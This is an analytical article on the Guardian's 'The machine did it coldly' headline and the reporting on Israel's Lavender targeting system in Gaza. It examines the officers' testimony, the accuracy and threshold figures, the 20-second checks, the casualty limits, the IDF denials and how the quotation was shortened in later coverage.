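# "The machine did it coldly": the Guardian's Lavender headline and the dispute over Israeli AI targeting

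## The headline, the investigation behind it and the full quotation

"The machine did it coldly" is a remark that an unnamed Israeli intelligence officer made about Lavender, a computer system that Israel's military used during the war in Gaza. The Guardian used it in the headline of a story published on 3 April 2024 (McKernan and Davies, 2024). The rest of the headline reads "Israel used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets", and the line beneath it mentions officers' claims that they had permission to kill civilians in pursuit of low-ranking militants. The officer was explaining why he trusted the machine, but in this context his remark sounds like an accusation.

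The war began on 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, attacked communities in southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Israel responded by bombing Gaza and then invading it with ground troops. Israeli forces killed some 15,000 Palestinians in the six weeks before a short ceasefire on 24 November, according to Palestinian Health Ministry figures cited in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the investigation from which the quotation comes. Most of what the officers describe happened in those weeks.

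The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham wrote the investigation for two sister outlets. +972 Magazine is a nonprofit that Palestinian and Israeli journalists run together, and Local Call is a Hebrew-language news site. Both are small. *+972 and Local Call*, a Global Investigative Journalism Network article about an April 2025 panel with Abraham and his editors, puts +972's full-time staff at six. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked first-hand with AI tools for generating targets. He withholds their names and identifies several by an initial. The quotation in the headline comes from B., a senior officer.

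Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, reported in Fortune the day after both outlets published that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian. The two stories therefore relied on the same interviews, so a claim's appearance in both is not independent confirmation. Meyer added that Fortune could not verify what the officers said. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, told the 2025 panel that any Israeli news item involving the army has to go through military censorship, and that journalists avoid some subjects because they know the censor would block them. Rapoport was speaking generally, but if the rule applied here, the published interviews presumably contain only what the censor allowed.

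The officers describe three tools. They say Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad (PIJ), a smaller armed group. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) calls Lavender a database. The Gospel, which +972 and Local Call had reported on in November 2023, proposes buildings and structures as targets, not people. Where's Daddy? tracked people Lavender had marked and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home.

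B. is also a source for the number in the Guardian's headline. Four of the six officers gave Abraham the figure of about 37,000 people. B. said this was the list "at its peak" and that "the numbers changed all the time", depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

### The passage, sentence by sentence

In +972 Magazine the passage has eight sentences, and the headline quotation is the seventh. The passage appears in a part of the article about the army's tolerance for error. Just before it, a different officer says that with so many targets, the protocol was to go ahead even without knowing whether the machine was right about a given person, because "statistically it's fine".

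B. begins, "It has proven itself." He seems to be agreeing with the other officer, but Abraham placed the two remarks side by side and does not print the question B. was answering. "It" could be Lavender or the practice of trusting Lavender on average. The practice seems more likely from B.'s second sentence, which says there is something about "the statistical approach" that "sets you to a certain norm and standard". The "you" is presumably the officer at the desk, who might apply a rule less strictly without the score.

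Although he is defending the tool, B. then says that there has been "an illogical amount of [bombings]" in the operation, and that this is "unparalleled, in my memory". An editor at +972 supplied the word in brackets. B. may be conceding that the bombing was excessive while maintaining that the tool was sound. Or he may be defending the tool on the grounds that when strikes come at such a rate, someone or something has to choose the targets very quickly, and he would rather it were not the people around him. The next sentence opens with "And", which slightly favours the second reading.

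In that fifth sentence B. says he has "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier "who lost a friend two days ago". The sixth makes clear that he includes himself among the soldiers whose judgement he distrusts: "Everyone there, including me, lost people on October 7."

B. says only at this point that the machine did it coldly, "and that made it easier". Coldness is a merit here because it means the absence of grief and of the wish for revenge. For similar reasons, people want a judge to step aside from a case in which the judge's relative was the victim. B. is worried about a grieving man having the power to put someone on a list of people to kill.

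The Guardian's readers may well have had this context too. *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, Arab News's retelling of the Guardian's story, introduces the remark as a claim that AI was more trustworthy than a potentially emotional human and keeps the sentence about everyone having lost people.

B. compares a statistical mechanism with a single grieving soldier, but Israel relied on neither in earlier wars. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived and when he was at home. Arab News, citing the Guardian, reports that several military personnel would discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off. That procedure also protects against one vengeful individual, but it worked for a few dozen names and could not have coped with tens of thousands. B.'s comparison is therefore fair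 only if one assumes, as he does in this passage, that the army should be hunting tens of thousands of low-ranking men in their homes.

### What "it" and "easier" mean

In "The machine did it coldly", "it" seems to refer to marking people as militants, one step before the killing. B. contrasts a statistical mechanism with a soldier, and the job that both could do is deciding who counts as a militant. The bombing is mentioned closer to the pronoun, but Lavender dropped no bombs. In B.'s own description, the air force came at five in the morning and hit the houses that he and his colleagues had marked. Still, the officers describe so little happening between the marking and the strike that B. may not have separated them in his own mind. He also presumably spoke Hebrew, so the pronouns of an English translation are weak evidence of what he meant.

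The meaning of "easier" is less clear, because B. does not say for whom, or in what way. It might just mean less work, since he says elsewhere that the automated procedure "saved a lot of time", but that reading fits the sentence badly. "That" refers to the machine's coldness, whereas the time savings came from automation.

More likely he means that it weighed on him less. B. may have found it easier to approve a strike because he believed that no one had picked the target out of grief, which made the choice seem fairer. Or he may have found it easier because he no longer had to pick the target himself and so felt more distant from the killing. The second explanation is more worrying, since people who feel far from what they are doing may do more of it. The eight sentences are compatible with both explanations, and both may be true.

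### What else B. said

B. is quoted throughout the article, and some of his other remarks would probably surprise readers who know him only from the headline. The officer says that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", which supports critics of military AI. Arab News attributes that remark to one source and the remark about coldness to "another", so they seem to come from two people with opposing views of the system. Abraham's article in +972 Magazine attributes both to B., and his attribution is more reliable because he conducted the interviews.

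The two remarks are consistent. If a grieving officer's judgement is worse than the machine's, overruling the machine makes things worse and merely approving its choices adds nothing. B. may have been describing his own uselessness without complaining about it. "Everything was statistical, everything was neat," he says at another point, "it was very dry." "Dry" is close in meaning to "coldly", and here too it is hard to tell whether he approves.

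B. knew that Lavender made mistakes. He says a man on the list might have handed his phone to a son or an older brother, and the army would then bomb that person at home with his family. According to B., this "happened often".

Some of B.'s objections were practical and show little concern for the people in the houses. At times the army defined Hamas membership so broadly that the system flagged police officers and civil defence workers. B. thought it "would be a shame to waste bombs" on them, since they "don't really endanger soldiers". When the army temporarily lowered the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill, he said this "made it really difficult for us to attack".

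He says the atmosphere in the first weeks was "painful and vindictive" and the rules were "very lenient". He says the military "took down four buildings when they knew the target was in one of them", which he calls crazy. People around him were frustrated that Israel was not attacking enough, while at the end of the day he would see that another thousand Gazans had died, most of them civilians. He recalls that before the strike of 2 December 2023 on the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya Battalion, he and his colleagues knew they would kill more than 100 civilians, which for him "crosses some red line".

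B. praises the way the machine chose targets and criticises how many bystanders the army was willing to kill, but his own testimony makes it hard to separate the tool from the policy. On days when too few people scored high enough, he says, officers accepted a lower score as sufficient for a strike. Superiors demanded more targets and "really shouted at us". The machine may have scored people without grief or anger, as B. says, but the people who decided how high a score had to be and how many civilian deaths to allow were under pressure and, by his description, in a vengeful mood.

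Abraham has described two kinds of sources. In GIJN's account of the panel, the first are people who joined or rejoined the intelligence services after 7 October, soon felt that they were taking part in atrocities, and wanted Israelis to know. The second "don't see what's wrong with what they did" and simply talk when an Israeli with a good accent calls them. Abraham spoke of the first group in an interview with Democracy Now! on 5 April 2024, two days after publication, describing members of the military who were "shocked by committing atrocities".

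B. does not belong squarely to either. The army drafted him immediately after 7 October and put him in a target operation room, and he came to regard its policy of killing as "disproportionate". The word has a legal sense, because the laws of war forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, but B. does not argue the legal point in anything that +972 prints. He told Abraham that he gave the interview partly because the policy also endangers Israelis. He grants that Israel is safer in the short term because it has hurt Hamas, but he fears the effect of grief in Gaza, as he did in the soldier who had lost a friend. He expects the bereaved families, "which is nearly everyone", to give Hamas its recruits ten years from now.

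## What the intelligence officers say Lavender did

According to B. and the other five officers, the army came to rely on Lavender because it had decided to kill far more people in their homes than it could identify. In earlier wars it bombed only senior commanders at home, since a bomb on a house usually kills the family as well. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. In CBC Radio's *Israel accused of using AI to choose Gaza targets* (2024), an interview broadcast five days after his investigation came out, Abraham put the wing's size at 30,000 to 40,000 people.

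Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so it did not know who most of them were or where they lived. B. tells +972 Magazine that attacking them automatically was "the Holy Grail", and that "once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy". This convincingly explains why the army automated target generation, given its decision to go after every militant.

### How the scoring worked

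According to the officers, military data scientists gave Lavender information about people Israel already believed to be Hamas or PIJ operatives. The software identified the characteristics, or "features", those people shared and looked for them in surveillance data on the rest of Gaza. It then gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. +972 says the data covered most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. On CBC, Abraham spoke of hundreds of thousands of people, "perhaps over a million".

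Abraham's article takes its examples of features from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, written under a pen name. The book does not mention Lavender. The examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Some of these are poor evidence in wartime. One officer points out that Palestinians change phones all the time in a war, and people whose homes Israel has bombed also change address. Human Rights Watch cautions that nobody without access to Lavender can fully know which data points raise a person's score.

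Human Rights Watch also infers, from a 2023 lecture by a Unit 8200 officer, that Lavender or a closely related system uses "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, the software learns from some people labelled as militants and a much larger group without labels. Most of the unlabelled people are civilians, but some are the undiscovered militants the army wants to find. When an unlabelled person gets a high score, the data alone cannot show whether the software has found a militant or made a mistake, so someone has to investigate that person separately.

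Officers chose a threshold score and treated people above it as militants. When they lowered it, as B. says they did on slow days, the list grew. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people, about 1.6 percent of Gaza's population and close to the number of militants the army believed existed. Officers may have set the threshold to match that number, but none of them says so in the published interviews. Abraham later called the threshold arbitrary in *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast about his reporting.

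### The sample and the 20-second check

For about the first two weeks of the war, analysts used Lavender only as an aid. Intelligence staff then manually investigated a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that it had correctly identified 90 percent as affiliated with Hamas. The army approved its lists for general use on that basis. The officers say that from then on they were to treat a marking more or less as an order. Abraham told CBC that they could look up the intelligence behind a marking but did not have to.

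The mistakes in the sample could have helped the data scientists improve the software. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, finds no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

Apart from an estimate of civilian deaths, the only remaining check before a strike on a junior militant's home was that the target was a man. An officer generally confirmed this by listening to a voice. Hamas and PIJ have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that the software had probably made a mistake. B. spent his 20 seconds per target on this check. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

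The check would catch a militant's phone that had passed to his wife, but not one that had passed to his brother or son. B. says most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind. The check also did not reliably protect children. One officer says Lavender marked some minors, because targets were normally over 17 but this "was not a condition".

Another officer defends the practice. He thinks verifying a senior commander is worth an analyst's time, but says of the lower ranks that "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". He says that in war you accept the software's margin of error and the risk of killing civilians. He is right that the old procedure would have taken too long, but a check could have been much shorter than that and still much longer than 20 seconds. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take roughly 6,200 hours, or twelve to thirteen days for fifty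 people working ten hours a day. Nobody has reported how many analysts the army could spare, or how many mistakes a ten-minute check would have caught, but the lack of time was partly due to the pace commanders wanted.

### From a name to a bombed house

The officers say the army preferred to strike these men at home because homes were easy to find. The surveillance systems could automatically link nearly everyone in Gaza to a house. Officers copied names from Lavender's list into Where's Daddy? and similar tracking programs. At first they entered several thousand people, including Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One officer says he later added about 1,200 names in a day "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, this seemed to him a serious decision for someone of his rank.

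Three officers say the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive ones. It therefore did not bomb junior militants who lived in high-rises, where it would have needed a more expensive bomb that can destroy a single floor. If they lived in low buildings, it could collapse the whole building on everyone inside. C., one of the three, says nobody minded when a strike did not go ahead, since there were "another 36,000 waiting".

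Officers also had to keep expected civilian deaths within a limit. A. puts it at 20 for each junior militant, and B. at 15 in the first week. The officers say the army applied the limit without weighing the man's importance or the individual case, and had previously allowed no civilian deaths for targets of this rank. The limit was far higher for senior commanders. One source says the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. For comparison, +972 cites Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State and said in 2021 that the United States typically allowed zero civilian deaths for a low-level commander and 30 for Osama bin Laden.

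In the podcast, Abraham multiplies the list's 40,000 houses by the allowance of up to 20 civilian deaths in each. He gets 800,000 people, more than a third of the population, and calls it genocide. The rules would have permitted that many deaths if the army had struck every house and used the full allowance each time. It did neither in the first six weeks, when about 15,000 people died.

The allowance also applied only to the predicted number of civilian deaths. +972 Magazine reports that software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half were thought to have left, a house with ten residents counted as five people, even if displaced relatives had since moved in. One officer recalls bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding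 inside.

Sometimes the target had left before the strike. One officer describes a man who was at home at eight in the evening but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the bomb fell at three in the morning. Two other families with children were in the building. In previous wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn who had died. The officers say the army dropped this step for junior targets, so it often did not know whether it had killed the target.

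United Nations figures fit this account. In the first month of the war, 6,120 of the dead, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families. These figures are strong evidence that Israeli strikes killed many families together, but they do not show which strikes began with a Lavender score.

### What ten percent of 37,000 means

If the 10 percent error rate found in the sample held for the whole list at its longest, 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 of them.

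The 90 percent accuracy figure is uncertain partly because it comes from a sample. Abraham does not know the sample's exact size, but if it was 300, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points either way. True accuracy could then plausibly lie between 86.6 and 93.4 percent, which would mean about 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes among 37,000 names. Even this range assumes that the staff judged everyone in the sample correctly.

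The threshold matters more, and nobody has said where it stood when the staff drew their sample. Lowering it adds people with weaker scores, and presumably fewer of them are militants. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people that was 90 percent accurate, and officers later lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, of whom only 70 percent were militants. The longer list would include 7,100 people who were not militants, up from 2,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how a correct figure of 90 percent could become misleading within days. With a stricter threshold, the software may have done better than 90 percent.

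It is also unclear what the staff counted as a mistake. +972 first describes the 90 percent as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas", but later says the other 10 percent were not members of its military wing. Those are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. One officer asks whether a former member, or someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary, counts as an operative.

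An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender says the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, who do rescue work, among its examples of militants. He thinks this made the software more likely to pick out civilians, because it was learning from people who communicated like civilians. The loose definition could also have hidden the problem. Suppose the staff counted 270 of 300 people as correctly identified, and 30 of the 270 were civil defence workers or police. The software would be 90 percent accurate at identifying people affiliated with Hamas, but 80 percent accurate at identifying members of its military wing.

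The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list and some of the people it targeted were not at home. The error rate also doesn't count the other people in the house. A. gives the example of one Hamas operative at home with ten civilians, usually women and children. Even if Lavender identified him correctly, the strike would still kill ten civilians. Abraham told CBC Radio that he worries most about how often the machine is right, because that accuracy lets an army kill on this scale.

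### Where the officers disagree

The officers differ most on how long the mass strikes on junior militants lasted. E. says they stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. But the army approved Lavender's lists for general use about two weeks into the war. If both dates are right, the army stopped bombing junior militants in large numbers at about the time it stopped checking their names, and the unchecked lists can explain only a small part of the death toll.

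Another officer remembers nearly the reverse. He says that a few weeks later, once Israeli brigades had entered Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. Abraham told CBC that the military used Lavender intensively for about two months. The officers may have worked in different places and seen different parts of the campaign, but the published interviews do not resolve the disagreement.

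They also remember the allowance differently. A. says 20 was the rule for most of his service. B. says the figure of 15 fell to five after the first week and then rose again, though he does not say how far. He also says that in the first week "you didn't really count people" in the houses, so the official limit may have meant little then.

The officers also disagree about the policy. A. says that "the principle of proportionality did not exist". Another officer was surprised to be bombing houses to kill ordinary foot soldiers, whom he called "garbage targets", but he found this more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises for "deterrence". All six agree to some degree with the army that Hamas places military assets among civilians, including tunnels under hospitals and schools. This agreement makes it harder to dismiss them as opponents of the war who said whatever would damage it.

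### How much weight six anonymous officers can bear

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper that discusses military targeting systems, notes that what is publicly known about Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The description of its workings here relies largely on six people whom one reporter, Abraham, found and chose to quote. Abraham says on the +972 Magazine podcast that he usually approaches sources himself and asks each contact to suggest others. He may talk to someone for six hours and use little of it, because his investigations concentrate on exposing war crimes. Sources found this way may know one another and repeat the same office talk, and an officer with a dull or reassuring story was less likely to be quoted.

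Abraham says that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a claim, and more for a big one. He has four sources for the figure of 37,000 and three for the use of unguided bombs. Other well-known details have fewer sources. The 20-second figure comes from B., each figure for the allowance comes from one officer, and Abraham told CBC that a single source gave him the size of the sample. None of the published quotations comes from someone who says he checked the sample, although the 90 percent figure depends on that check.

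The military censor also read the article before publication. Abraham told CBC that the censor let through more than he expected but cut some things, and that he could not explain in detail how Where's Daddy? detected that someone had come home. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how often the system led the military to bomb the wrong house.

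## What the Israeli military denies and what other evidence shows

The Israeli military denies using the kind of system the officers describe. In a statement to the Guardian, also posted on its website, the military says it has no AI system that picks out militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources about members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

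Much of the statement describes rules. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition, and IDF procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike. These descriptions could be accurate even if B. spent 20 seconds on each target, since he could have been breaking the directives or following orders that ignored them. The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott notes in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) that the IDF does not explicitly deny the 20-second check.

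The IDF's account of its practice contradicts the officers more directly. It says that it does not assess harm to civilians "categorically", does not carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive, and never had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also says that the "clear majority" of its munitions are precision-guided. According to +972 Magazine, CNN reported in December 2023 that US intelligence put the unguided share at about 45 percent, which would leave a narrow majority guided. These overall shares can't show whether the officers' claim about unguided munitions is true, because it concerned only strikes on junior militants.

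The military worded its reply to +972 differently. It denied using AI to "incriminate" people, the army's term for establishing that they are militants, but called its systems "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination". This is closer to the officers' account than "simply a database", because it describes the tools as helping officers decide who is a militant.

In June 2024 the military published a longer explanation, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), which it last updated in October 2026. It says that a person's inclusion in Lavender "cannot be solely relied upon" to make him a target. An analyst has to identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also denies that its tools select targets autonomously. The officers Abraham interviewed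 also said that people approved Lavender's choices, but almost without looking.

### A database or a predictive system

The strongest evidence on this point is a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, months before the war, by "Col. Yoav", then head of the data science and AI centre in Israel's Unit 8200. He spoke about the fighting in Gaza in May 2021. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, he said his unit started from known groups, worked out their circle of personal connections, calculated relevant features, ranked the results and set thresholds. He said the new methods helped produce 200 targets in ten days, work that had at times taken almost a year.

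Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes Yoav on a tool "we have built and are operating today", which used a list of people already incriminated to find "dangerous people". +972 Magazine later obtained footage of his lecture and the slides, which show a machine rating Palestinians by how similar they are to known Hamas operatives. Yoav also told the audience that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

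None of the three outlets quotes him using the name Lavender, so he may have been describing another system. The Washington Post's reporting makes that less likely. For an investigation published in December 2024, the Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the military's AI tools. Three of them said that Lavender dated from 2020 and scored people much as Abraham's officers describe. If the date is right, Lavender existed before the 2021 operation. +972 says the army developed it for the current war, which may be an error or may refer to a later version.

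Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, defends the military's description in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He calls Lavender a "smart database" and says it has no predictive function because it does not anticipate who might *become* a member of an armed group. This is the everyday sense of "predict", but in machine learning the word also covers estimating something already true but unknown, such as whether a man is a militant today. The IDF's denial is about whether a person *is* a terrorist, so Schmitt's reading of the word does not support it.

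Lavender may well be a database too. The Post's sources say it stored images of Hamas members, which soldiers compared with photographs of people in their homes, and a database can easily hold a score beside each name. The military's description therefore seems incomplete, and its denial that Lavender predicts anything is hard to believe. The denial would be accurate only if the military had abandoned the tool Yoav described or meant something very narrow by "predict".

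RUSI found no indication that the military had a process for correcting its model during the Gaza war. But Yoav said in the lecture that intelligence officers' feedback improved the algorithm and that his unit updated its systems 150 times during the 2021 operation. The military evidently knew how to correct its systems, but neither he nor the officers say whether it corrected Lavender after 7 October.

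### Independent review or a rubber stamp

Some analysts did much more checking than B. describes. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's "target factory" around the clock early in the war. Many of the analysts had to vet what Lavender and the Gospel recommended, which took from three minutes to five hours.

But the Post also found that the army weakened the checks. Two people said analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male. This person thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but objected that "they sometimes cut all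 the work".

This is good support for B.'s account, though it may not be wholly independent. Both outlets protect their sources' identities, so the person who described the male-only check to the Post could be someone Abraham had already interviewed. The Post's account also suggests that B.'s experience was not universal, since analysts in some places seem to have done the review the IDF describes, while officers elsewhere did almost none.

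The figure of 300 soldiers also weakens the argument that the army had no time. If half of them were on duty at any hour, they could have spent ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in about 41 hours. That schedule is unrealistic because they had other work, including the buildings proposed by the Gospel, but a short check of everyone was probably feasible. A full investigation of everyone was not. At five hours a name, the same soldiers would have needed 51 days, and the army could not have kept up its pace of bombing.

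Schmitt objects that critics isolate the 20 seconds from the rest of the targeting process. In his Lieber Institute article, he says a higher-level intelligence officer then vets the analyst's conclusion, and the people planning the attack decide whether to go ahead. A quick look at one stage would matter less if someone looked carefully at the next. But Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses Lavender, and he bases his account of the later steps on the military's own explanations. B. mentions only one further condition for bombing a marked man, an examination of the expected harm to civilians.

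Former senior officials told the Post that intelligence reports did not indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," one of them said, and he doubted that even the person preparing a report always knew the difference. A commander could still reject a strike, but even a conscientious one may not have known which names needed more scrutiny.

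### Whether the marked names were a target list

The IDF says Lavender is not a list of *confirmed* operatives, which is compatible with much of what the officers say. They agree that nobody had confirmed most of the names, but they claim the army bombed people anyway.

In its June 2024 explanation, the IDF goes further, saying that its tools "do not constitute the sole basis for determining targets eligible to strike". The soldier who told the Post about uncorroborated attacks contradicts this. In other cases the IDF's claim could be true in a very weak sense, because an officer who listened to a voice and judged it to be a man's had technically relied on something besides Lavender.

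Yoav's lecture does not settle the dispute over whether the threshold he described was for attacking someone or for having an analyst start investigating him. +972 quotes him as saying "We rank the results and determine the threshold [at which to attack a target]", but its editors added the words in brackets. The Jerusalem Post's version mentions only thresholds.

The military also keeps a classified database of named militants. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, revealed the database, which listed 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and PIJ. Sources said the names came from the groups' internal documents. By May 2025 the military believed it had killed about 8,900 of the people listed, counting 7,330 deaths as certain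 and 1,570 as probable.

The article does not mention Lavender, and its figures cannot show how many of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were bombed. The database leaves out anyone Lavender marked by mistake, unless his name also appeared in the documents. The officers say the army stopped checking whether strikes on junior militants had succeeded, so the database probably also misses many who died at home. Intelligence sources told +972 that the true number of dead militants was likely higher than the database showed.

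If anything, the database slightly supports the IDF's account, since a separate list built from captured documents fits the IDF's claim that Lavender was never the list of confirmed operatives. But if the army captured most of those documents during its ground invasion, the documents could not have guided the strikes of the first weeks.

The military's replies to this story are a reason to be cautious about its denials in general. It first sent +972 and Local Call a statement that did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, it said it wanted to "rephrase" and called the figures incorrect. A spokesperson did not immediately respond when asked why the answers differed.

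### Fixed limits on civilian deaths

Later reporting supports the officers most strongly on the casualty allowance, for which A. gave Abraham a figure of 20. In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation for which seven reporters interviewed more than 100 people, including senior military officials, according to JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. According to the summary in Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the investigation found that immediately after the Hamas attack the military authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of targets at a risk of up to 20 civilian deaths.

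Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimonies, told The Washington Post that the acceptable ratio was about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member, which matches B.'s figure. The Post also quotes Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, as saying that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a *high-level* militant. Mimran's account is useful because he has elsewhere defended the military's use of these tools, arguing that lawyers and senior officers examine the tools' recommendations.

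The IDF answered the Times in a 700-word statement that, according to The Jerusalem Post, acknowledged a change in its rules of engagement but maintained that its methods had consistently been lawful. In its April statement to the Guardian, the IDF said that a separate policy, on who counts as a lawful target, "did not change during the course of the war". The IDF's position is that any member of Hamas's military wing may be attacked, whatever his rank, and A. agrees that this is "clearly permitted".

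It therefore seems safe to accept that limits of roughly 15 to 20 civilians existed. It is less certain how officers made decisions within those limits. An officer may have been allowed to approve a strike without asking a superior but still required to weigh each case. A.'s remark that a militant could be bombed with 20 civilians "even without special permission" fits this reading. But Abraham's sources say that nobody weighed the individual case.

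The difference matters legally because the test of proportionality applies to each attack separately, and a fixed number does not vary with what a particular strike would achieve. Killing an anti-tank fighter just before a battle might justify more risk to bystanders than killing a man who guards a warehouse. If officers treated 20 deaths as acceptable in both cases, they were not applying the rule the IDF says it follows.

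Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary he made with Rachel Szor. The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, and the film draws on 24 intelligence and military insiders. HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, and Mark Zlochin have objected to its editing and questioned whether its speakers had first-hand knowledge. The additional witnesses strengthen the case if they are different people from the six officers of 2024. But Abraham again helped choose what to show, so the film is a weaker check on his earlier work than an investigation by other reporters would be. The objection about first-hand knowledge is weak against B.'s account of his own 20-second checks, but stronger against the figure of 90 percent accuracy, which appears to be second-hand.

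### What outside analysts add

Most legal and military analysts have worked from the same interviews and official statements as everyone else. Elliott uses them to reconcile the two accounts, suggesting that the military designed Lavender to help analysts find people worth investigating, and that officers began using it to validate targets under the pressure of October 2023. On this view, the IDF is describing how the process should work, while the officers are describing what happened in practice. This is plausible and fits the Post's later reporting, but it does not explain the IDF's denial that the software predicts anything.

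Elliott notes that the air force announced it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. From Mimran's estimate of at most 50 lawyers on rotating shifts, Elliott guesses that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. Each would then have had about 17 minutes per target. Elliott finds it hard to believe that they could make careful legal judgements at that pace, amid national trauma and fury.

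This is evidence of haste, but not about Lavender. The army approved Lavender's lists for general use only about two weeks into the war, and the Post reports that the first bombing drew on a bank of targets compiled over years. Some of the 3,600 had presumably already been reviewed, although Elliott points out that the army would still have needed fresh estimates of who was nearby.

In a comment beneath the article, Cox, a former US military lawyer, warned against relying on unnamed sources and replied that lawyers do not have to review every target, though doing so is a best practice when time allows. That may be right in general, but Israel had set itself a higher standard. Five people told the Post that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate every proposed target before it entered the target bank.

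Schmitt's main contribution is a legal argument for the tools. An army must take feasible steps to verify that its targets are not civilians, and software that gathers everything known about a person makes an analyst less likely to miss something. He argues that failing to use such a system could break the law in some circumstances. The argument depends on the analyst reading what the software has gathered. B. says that officers did not have to read it, and that they used the time they saved to produce more targets.

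The analyst writing for RUSI initially argued that the Gospel played a limited role in targeting, but says the reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions. He concludes that Israel has used AI more for speed than for accuracy, though he cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* also relies mainly on what analysts told reporters.

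Human Rights Watch researchers examined new material, including personal data of Gaza residents, that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. The material shows something about the information the military holds, but not how officers used Lavender's scores. The organization's technical objection to Where's Daddy? is more relevant to the strikes on homes. The system apparently relies on the location of mobile phones, and Human Rights Watch argues in a companion summary that such data is too inaccurate for military decisions, especially after the damage to Gaza's communications networks. If so, the army could have identified a militant correctly and still bombed a house he was not in.

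## How the quotation spread and what people took it to mean

The Guardian's headline quoted only one of B.'s eight sentences. Writers who quoted him afterwards included different sentences from the rest, and their choices changed what he seemed to be talking about.

### The shortened versions

On 5 April 2024, two days after the story came out, the Scottish website Bella Caledonia published *Lavender: the First AI Genocide Device*, with the passage's last two sentences directly under the title. Further down, the article joins "unparalleled, in my memory" to "The machine did it coldly", leaving out the two sentences in which B. says he prefers a statistical mechanism to a grieving soldier and that he had lost people too.

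Bella Caledonia does not show the gap. It also drops the earlier sentence about the number of bombings, so "unparalleled" now seems to describe the machine, and "it" seems to mean the killing rather than the marking of targets. Anyone who read only this version could reasonably think B. was a horrified witness, although the site links to the whole investigation.

The Conversation reversed the order the following week. In its version, the machine's coldness "made it easier" to carry out "large numbers of strikes". B. never says what became easier. He may have been talking about his conscience, but The Conversation made the remark about the number of strikes.

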